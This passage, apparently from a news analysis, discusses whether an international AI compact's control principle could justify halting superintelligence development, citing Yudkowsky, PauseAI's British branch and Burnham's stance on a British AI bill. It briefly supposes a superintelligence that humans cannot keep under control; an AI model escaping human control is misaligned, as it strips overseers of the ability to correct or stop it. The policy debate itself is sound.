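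The principle could support a halt. If nobody knows how to keep control of a superintelligence, as Yudkowsky believes, then a country that takes the principle seriously cannot allow anyone to build one. But a developer could accept the principle, say that its engineers can switch off its next model, and start training. The four subjects of the compact mostly concern how companies build and use AI. To forbid a model, the compact would also need someone with the authority to reject a developer's assurances.

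Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, could give that authority to its own regulator without waiting for the G20. PauseAI's British branch has asked for roughly this for three years. But Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. Countries including China and the United States, whose president opposes global rules, would have to agree on those principles.
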